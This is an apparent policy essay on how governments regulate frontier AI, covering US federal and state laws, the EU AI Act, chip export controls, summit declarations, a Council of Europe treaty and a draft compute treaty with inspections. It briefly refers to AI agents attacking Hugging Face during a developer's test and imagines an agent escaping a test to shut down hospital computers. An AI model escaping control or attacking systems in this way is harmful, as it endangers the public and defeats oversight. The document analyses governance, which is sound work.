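The federal government has tried harder to limit state AI laws than to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denying certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Congress does have that authority, known as pre-emption.

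Political pressure has nevertheless had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

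The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she also wants disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and that her Republican co-sponsor hasn't agreed to the changes. The Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so the stricter version has better prospects than in July, although Trump could veto it.

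Americans are having a smaller version of the argument about global regulation. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, thinks states should handle issues like children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms. Keith (2026) reported both views in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia's division of labour is sensible, but it depends on Congress being able to bind all 50 states, and no legislature has that power over all countries.

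For now, federal oversight is mostly voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked, but did not require, developers to submit models for cybersecurity and national security checks. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these checks, which makes it hard for the public to judge how good they are.

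The accord of 29 September is just as weak legally. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to make sure the models don't hack other systems. The accord leaves open who will choose the outside auditors and what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). But the signatories did accept in the text that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

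### Market access and the Brussels effect

A government can also regulate foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in its market. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe even if they were trained in California or Shenzhen, so their developers must comply or give up their European customers. A developer will follow the European rules everywhere if that costs less than making a separate European version. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect*. She argued that it depends on a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily move away, and a product that is expensive to split into regional versions.

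Powerful AI meets some of these conditions. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer would be foolish to train a second one only for Europe. If the EU requires tests for dangerous capabilities, developers will therefore test the same model that Americans and Indians use. But companies can cheaply vary the service built around a model, for example by labelling AI-generated pictures for users in France but not in Texas. We should therefore expect the Brussels effect to be stronger for rules about training and testing than for rules about how companies treat users of the finished product.

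The evidence is mixed. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own safety frameworks before the Act became law, so their signatures don't prove that Europe changed what they do elsewhere. Meta also kept some models out of the EU in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty, mainly over data protection, which suggests that developers are sometimes willing to sell later or less in Europe.

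Other legislatures may also copy European ideas, whether or not companies do. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does on "high-risk" ones. Colorado's first AI law took a similar approach, but the state has abandoned much of it. Opposition from a powerful government can evidently reverse European influence on other countries' laws.

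The EU has delayed some of its rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys has until August 2028. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that a hiring system put on the market before its deadline could stay outside the rules indefinitely unless its maker changes it significantly. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued by contrast that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the problem.

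The EU kept to its timetable for the duties that matter most for powerful AI, those on general-purpose models. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, demand access to their models and, if necessary, restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. A company with worldwide turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law.

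A regulator also needs people who can tell whether a developer's safety case is sound. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. They can require developers to do much of the testing but will struggle to check the results for every frontier model, particularly if developers release new ones every few months.

The Act may also not apply to a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research in California, because it mainly covers models that developers put on the market or build into products. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that plans to eventually sell a model in Europe has reason to prepare for the rules during development, but California has much better access to the test itself.

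China also uses market access. Its interim measures apply to foreign companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, and the authorities can block services that break the rules. The measures don't cover research or internal use that doesn't serve the Chinese public. China still has no comprehensive AI law. Its cabinet included one in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but has so far relied on narrower rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) described the Chinese system as centralised on safety but decentralised on innovation. Centralised control over safety should make it easier for Beijing to stop a Chinese developer, but other governments can't rely on it to do so.

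### Export controls on chips

Export controls let a state influence developers that it can't regulate directly. The United States requires a licence to sell certain chips to certain countries, and it can refuse to grant one. It can also add a foreign company to the Entity List, a register of buyers that face special restrictions. The rules extend to many chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan needs a licence to sell them to China. A supplier that breaks the rules risks prosecution and the loss of American technology it needs to stay in business.

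American control over chips works because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Because TSMC and ASML are foreign, the United States needs some help from its allies. The control is therefore partly a small international arrangement, even though most of the rules come from Washington.

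The controls have had gaps, and the US government has changed its mind about them. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only on 16 November. A week later the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that investigators suspected of smuggling, to the Entity List. Lau and colleagues report that Congress is considering tougher controls, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

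Even perfect export controls on chips would only limit how much compute a Chinese company has, without making it test its models or keep dangerous ones secret. A compute shortage may delay a dangerous model, or it may push developers to find more efficient ways to train one. Washington could instead offer chips on condition that buyers accept inspections and safety rules. That would use American power to get something closer to international regulation, but buyers would have to trust Washington not to keep adding conditions.

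### The American case for local rules

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance should serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local". He wanted governments to update existing rules for each sector and use of AI, so that companies would know what to expect and adopt the technology faster. He thought a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also feared that centralised control in the name of safety could serve tyranny.

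His argument is persuasive for many ordinary uses of AI. A health regulator already knows how to assess a diagnostic tool, and Indians and Americans may reasonably want different rules on AI in schools. If a bad credit-scoring system harms people in one country, that country's government has the information and the incentive to correct it. A global authority would probably be slower and know less about local conditions.

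The case for regulation by sector is much weaker for powerful AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a developer's test, so no sector's regulator was clearly responsible for them. The Stimson Center similarly criticised a 2024 congressional report for favouring regulation by sector when large language models create problems that cut across sectors. Someone has to regulate the model itself as well as its uses, although that could still be a national agency.

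The administration doesn't apply the local principle consistently either. It wants a single national standard to replace the states' own rules, and in June it decided which foreigners could use an American model. Kratsios promised other countries AI infrastructure under their own control: "They build it; it's yours." That may be true when a country owns the data centre and holds the model's weights, but foreign customers didn't have that control over Fable 5, which they used through Anthropic's service.

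In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, took a somewhat softer line. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reports that he was "highly skeptical" of supranational governing bodies but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration hadn't decided how to address these problems. His position allows governments to cooperate without a global regulator, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI governance must always be local.

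### Where national law runs out

The clearest limit on national and regional law is that courts can't give orders to developers in a rival country. The EU can exclude American and Chinese developers from its market, but that won't stop a government from supporting a model for its own security. Chip controls can slow such a project, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese developers were already releasing open-weight models that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and were getting closer to a competitor to Mythos.

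The June order also shows how little control national law has over published models. Kimi K2.7, from a family of Chinese models with openly published weights, was one of the models that could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. Suspending Fable 5 therefore didn't deprive a determined attacker of that capability.

The third gap is the government's own use of AI. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and only companies made promises in the White House accord. In the United States, one check has been a supplier's willingness to refuse. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rule out using its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "any lawful purpose". Kahn reports that Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and that the Pentagon declared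 the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. Another company may accept the Pentagon's terms. The public would then depend on Congress and the courts to decide which forms of surveillance are lawful, and on officials to follow those decisions when the work is secret.

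## What have countries agreed so far?

By December 2026 governments had signed many texts about AI, but none that stops a state or company from training or releasing a dangerous model. They have a treaty that is not yet in force, a United Nations panel that writes reports, a new organisation in Shanghai, an emergency channel between Washington and Beijing, and a growing number of declarations. International agreements could in principle cover what national law does not reach, such as developers in a rival country and governments' own military use of AI. So far they have hardly done so, and the treaty deliberately excludes national defence.

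### A treaty waiting for ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty, which was opened for signature in Vilnius, is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must apply principles such as transparency, non-discrimination and privacy to the AI that its public authorities use. For private companies, it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

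The convention has important exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided they respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A lawyer might argue that the July break-in at Hugging Face met that condition, but a company training a dangerous model on its own computers probably would not. The security exemption is also relevant to Harari's fear of surveillance, because governments that spy on their citizens usually say they do so for national security.

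In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention. They include the United States, which signed under President Biden, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member of the Council, and none of the 20 states belongs to the EU, so the missing ratifications will most likely come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Ratifying required little change from the EU, because it declared that it would meet its duties regarding private companies through its existing AI Act.

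The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial publication Portfolio. The convention has the form of a binding treaty, but for now governments mainly use it to express support. They can take credit for signing without having to change their own laws. Signing still legally obliges a state to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Once the convention is in force, each party will have to report on its own compliance within two years and periodically after that. The parties' representatives will meet to discuss problems and make recommendations, but they will have no power to punish anyone.

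### The United Nations' panel and dialogue

In September 2024, the members of the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called it the first universal agreement on AI governance. The compact led to a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governments scheduled the Dialogue's first full meeting for July 2026 in Geneva and kept military uses of AI off the agenda.

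At the launch, Guterres described the panel as an early warning system, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026. It published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risks of losing human control, in September, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

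Reports of this kind may do more good than they seem to, because a panel that convinced both the US and Chinese governments of the same danger could make them more willing to pause, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But the panel's experts can't make a company hand over a model for study, and Guterres could only encourage researchers at the leading laboratories to engage with them. CSIS also found disagreement over who should control the panel. Many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries wanted governments to shape it.

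### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. China-US Focus notes that the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most advanced models could do catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for dealing with severe risks.

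The hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 widened the agenda. The final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025), covers safety alongside jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. Sixty countries and organisations signed it, including China and the EU. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) reports that the United States and Britain did not sign, and that Britain thought the statement did too little about national security.

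A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. The United States endorsed it even though Michael Kratsios had told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance. The two positions were compatible because the declaration relied on voluntary measures. The summits, renamed from AI Safety to AI Action and then to AI Impact, attracted more countries as they focused less on catastrophe.

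### Washington and Beijing

Officials from the United States and China also held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty committed either country to the Geneva talks, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that they did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

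Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated those talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while American officials saw them more narrowly as a way to manage security risks. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to try again, and at the Washington summit in September they added the channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

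Even so, such a channel could matter a great deal in a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and shut down hospital computers in Shanghai, Chinese officials might take this for an American attack. A call from Washington could prevent retaliation, provided that American officials knew about the escape and admitted it, and the Chinese believed them. The centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing (CISS) gives this kind of misreading as one of its main reasons for cooperating.

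The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Rediff (2026) compared this with the report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which did not mention that agreement and said only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

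If both governments accept Bessent's account, they have gone further than they did in Lima, where the subject was only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak standard, because an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes is involved in every decision despite having just over a second for each.

### The new initiatives of 2026

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, and China's foreign minister signed for his government. WAICO is to be an independent organisation of states that promotes cooperation and global governance and helps make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The aims that Xinhua lists would not give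 it the power to inspect data centres or forbid models.

Two months later Finland and Norway tried a different approach. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The call had 20 countries behind it. Some newspapers counted 22, which is the number of names on the list, but two of those names are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)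 noted.

France had its own text by 9 November, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers that sign it promise to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in one public repository. This would let Kenya's government, for example, compare two models without testing either.

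News reports disagree about who signed, mostly because they counted different things:

- The first signatories were six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, according to the Canadian government's list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).
- Seven companies took part in the meeting that produced the call, so this figure measures attendance.
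- Japan took part too, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counted it as an early endorser, but it is not on the Canadian list.
- Two weeks later President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, as dpa-AFX reported. The call had stayed open for signature, so the higher figures are compatible with the first list.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the declaration at the start, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that it would never work without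 regulators to follow up. As a remedy, Macron has since suggested making acceptance of the principles a condition of market access. That would turn a voluntary promise into something like the EU's power over foreign developers, though each government would have to pass its own law.

The latest appeal came on 23 November, at the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, when Guterres asked UN members to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks. Al Jazeera reported that he wanted the framework within a year, backed by independent oversight. He also asked for safety assessments that countries can compare and for help with testing AI in local conditions (WAM (2026)). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

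### What governments want, and why they build rival institutions

The United States used to favour international rules more than it does now. CSIS lists the steps it supported, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's 2019 principles to the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty. The second Trump administration prefers to spread American chips, models and standards abroad, so that other countries adopt American practice by buying American products. It also thinks that international bodies tend to make burdensome rules and are open to Chinese influence. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His government accepts narrow deals with Beijing, though Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according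 to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

China says it wants the UN to play the central role in AI governance and every country to take part, so that it does not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Its foreign ministry justified the talks with Washington by saying that the two leading AI powers need to work together for the common welfare (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Scholars at Tsinghua CISS give a more specific reason to cooperate. They worry that AI could give small groups biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, which they argue would benefit neither country. Another Chinese expert, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety China, thinks a sweeping framework with the United States is unrealistic and recommends narrow projects, such as joint exercises and technical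 exchanges on testing.

Many Americans suspect that China has another motive for supporting UN-based governance. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees it as a chance to weaken American leadership and win goodwill among developing countries. At the Security Council in September 2025, a Chinese vice foreign minister condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", clearly referring to American export controls. Rules made by consensus would reduce American influence, and a headquarters in Shanghai may increase China's. After his September summit with Xi, Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

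This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that China's stated fears are false, since a government can fear engineered viruses and also enjoy writing the rules. A better test is whether China will accept rules that burden it, such as letting foreigners evaluate its developers' models. The Nordic call and the Paris Call both ask for independent evaluation, and neither China nor the United States had signed either one when it opened. No agreement that either country has made so far would burden it much.

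Unlike the United States, the EU has strict rules and few leading developers, so it gains if others adopt similar rules and its companies no longer face a heavier regulatory burden than their competitors. That helps explain why it ratified the convention first and why the president of its Commission signed the Nordic call. Among its members, Germany and Spain signed the call at once, while France, Italy and Poland did not, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

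Smaller and poorer states often care more about getting AI than about restraining it. In 2025, Iraq spoke for a large group of developing countries when it asked the Global Dialogue to deal with gaps in infrastructure and skills. Guterres has proposed a fund for this purpose. Middle-sized economies worry more about dependence, much as Harari does. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) presents a plan for such countries to build frontier models together, because those that can't build their own will have to choose "between dependence and weakness". A country in that position may feel threatened by a treaty that freezes the current ranking of AI powers.

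These aims lead governments to prefer different forums, because the choice of forum largely decides who has influence. China has many supporters in the UN General Assembly. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, finds the UN large and looks to the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of major economies, while Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, wants to write safety standards there. Prestige also matters. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that France may have held back from the Nordic call because it wanted to launch a text rather than just sign one.

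These initiatives share some supporters, which makes them less like two hostile blocs. Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO and signed the Nordic call, Bahrain signed both the Nordic call and the Paris Call, and Guterres attended the ceremony in Shanghai before welcoming the Nordic call in September. Governments can join several initiatives because membership requires so little of them. They would have to choose more carefully if one initiative required inspections and another forbade its members to accept them.

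### How much of this binds anyone?

Governments can cooperate by talking, reporting to each other, adopting shared standards, or accepting enforceable limits. So far, they have mostly agreed to talk about AI, with some reporting and the beginnings of shared standards.

| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | Content | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU has ratified | Binding on parties once in force | Respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law; defence excluded, national security exempt | Parties report on themselves |
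| UN Global Digital Compact, panel and dialogue, 2024–26 | Open to all UN members | None | Scientific reports and yearly talks on non-military AI | None |
| AI summits, 2023–26 | More than 80 countries by New Delhi | None | Declarations and voluntary company promises | None |
| WAICO, July 2026 | 29 founding states | An agreement to create an organisation | Cooperation and global governance | None announced |
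| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Two states | Political promise | Talks and emergency contact | None announced |
| US–China statement on military AI, November 2026 | Two states | Political promise, as Bessent reported it | Human involvement in military decisions | None announced |
| Nordic call, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | None | Testing, incident reports and study of a new institution | None |
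| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | None | Shared evaluation, early warnings and ways to interrupt models | Outside evaluators, but no penalties |
| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | An appeal to all UN members | None | Talks on a risk-management framework | Independent oversight proposed |

Even without enforcement, talk and reporting can give states some of the assurance they need in a stag hunt. The Paris Call could provide the most assurance if its repository is built, because outsiders would then see the same test results for competing models. But neither the United States nor China, the states whose reassurance matters most, was among its first signatories.

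These arrangements are still far from enforceable limits, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a Chinese developer announces that next month it will publish the weights of a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The American government could raise the issue through its new channel with Beijing, and the Chinese government could reply that it was already dealing with it. The UN panel could write a brief, and WAICO might hold a meeting in Shanghai. Neither the convention nor the Paris Call would apply, unless China or the developer had since joined. Only the Chinese government could stop the release, under Chinese law, just as only the American authorities could stop a release by an American developer.

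The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to an enforceable international limit on AI. It works because the EU's 27 members had already agreed, over decades and for other reasons, to obey a common court and let a common authority enforce shared laws. No other group of states has done that for AI.

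## What would a binding agreement contain, and could compliance be checked?

Researchers have proposed several kinds of binding agreement on powerful AI, and they disagree most about what would make a state comply. Some proposals rely on inspectors or trade, others on a share in a joint project or the fear of attack. All of them require governments to be able to find out what is happening in other countries' data centres.

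### The main designs

Many proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes aren't diverting material to weapons. Governments declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks these declarations using inspectors and cameras. An AI version would track chips instead of uranium. It would suit states that mainly want assurance that others are limiting AI development too, as in a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

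An inspectorate has little power over a state it catches cheating. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, which then decides whether to act. The United States and China both have a veto there, so a similar agency for AI could expose cheating by either country, but that country could block any punishment. Inspectors would also learn less from tracking chips than from tracking uranium, because a thief can copy a model without moving any chips, while stolen uranium leaves a gap in the accounts.

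Trager and colleagues propose enforcing the rules through trade. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each country's regulator upholds agreed minimum standards. Other countries would then refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country chips. Aviation already works in a similar way. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can ban the airlines of a country that falls short.

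Sanctions often fail because each country would rather leave the cost to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. This would put a lot of pressure on a small country but much less on the United States, since few governments could do without American software. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI had helped to design a car. And the scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its armed forces or spies. Trager and colleagues accept this gap because they expect serious risks to come first from private developers, and they think civilian rules could be a testing ground for military ones.

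A joint laboratory would be meant to end the race between AI developers instead of policing it. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a single global AI project, in which developers who now hurry for fear of being overtaken could decide together how much to spend on safety. But founding a laboratory doesn't stop anyone from competing with it, so Finke assumes that limits on everybody else would stay in place. CERN publishes its results, but an AI project couldn't safely publish the weights of a dangerous model. Finke doubts that many governments would want to create something that might become powerful relative to any one of them.

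In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarise the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*: no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so it would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent danger to its survival. According to Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the sabotage could mean cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on them and their power supply.

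Deterrence doesn't require rivals to trust each other or sign anything. But a state can only deter a project it knows about, and it has to judge how close that project is to superintelligence. It may strike too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre, or strike after somebody has already copied the model elsewhere. A treaty could reduce both dangers by setting limits on AI development in advance.

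### A compute treaty, step by step

The most detailed plan for such a treaty is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a full draft with 15 articles. Scher and colleagues want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet.

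Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The ban is strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed its threshold by mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three other proposals with a fixed ban, all much looser, with one set at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. The proposed limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand because little is known about how much training makes a model dangerous.

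The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states might join later. A technical body under the Council would run the system. One hypothetical case is a Japanese company that owns 5,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that the draft uses as its unit of computing power.

Japan would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, connections and, if possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Companies could still own their chips, but they would have to keep them at declared sites that foreign inspectors could visit.

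**Approval.** Suppose the company wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, training would take about 14 hours. But Japan would first have to report the run and let the technical body see the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both sides would have to approve the run in writing. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

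**Monitoring.** The company could keep running existing models for its customers, but inspectors would need to know that it wasn't secretly training a new one. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. They could also restrict the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting the company run its models. If no method gave enough assurance, the company would have to switch its chips off.

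If South Korea suspected that Japan was hiding a data centre, it could demand an explanation, and Japan would have 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to answer it. South Korea could then ask the Council for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council agreed, Japan would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, and the draft makes them a last resort.

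The procedure is much weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and letting them use their own intelligence agencies to verify compliance. Any member could also take protective action on credible evidence, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

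Between Washington and Beijing, the treaty would therefore depend on much the same threat as deterrence without one. But it would give them agreed limits, routine inspections and a chance to ask questions before anyone attacked. These could matter a great deal if the evidence was ambiguous, as it probably would be.

### Who goes first?

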